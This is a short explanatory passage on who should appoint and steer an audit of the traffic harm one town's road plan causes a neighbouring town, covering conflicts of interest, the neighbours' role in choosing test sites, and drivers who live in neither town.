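A council that gains from plan A is a poor choice to supervise an audit of the harm plan A does next door. It could pick an auditor who asks few questions, or limit the contract to the town's own roads. The two councils could instead appoint the auditor jointly and share the cost, or a regional transport authority could appoint and pay the auditor.

The neighbour's representatives would help most in choosing what to test. They know which junctions jam and which lanes drivers use to avoid them, so they should be able to propose test cases and locations for traffic counters. The auditor should take the readings, because the representatives have a reason to exaggerate the harm. They should also see the results, since being told about a harm is of little use to them if they can't check its size.

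Some outsiders, such as lorry drivers and long-distance commuters, may lose time in the queue but live in neither town, so neither council represents them. The two councils could agree on a plan that suits their residents but delays these drivers. A hauliers' association or a passengers' group could speak for some of them. To account for the rest, the auditor could count every vehicle in the queue, wherever its driver lives.
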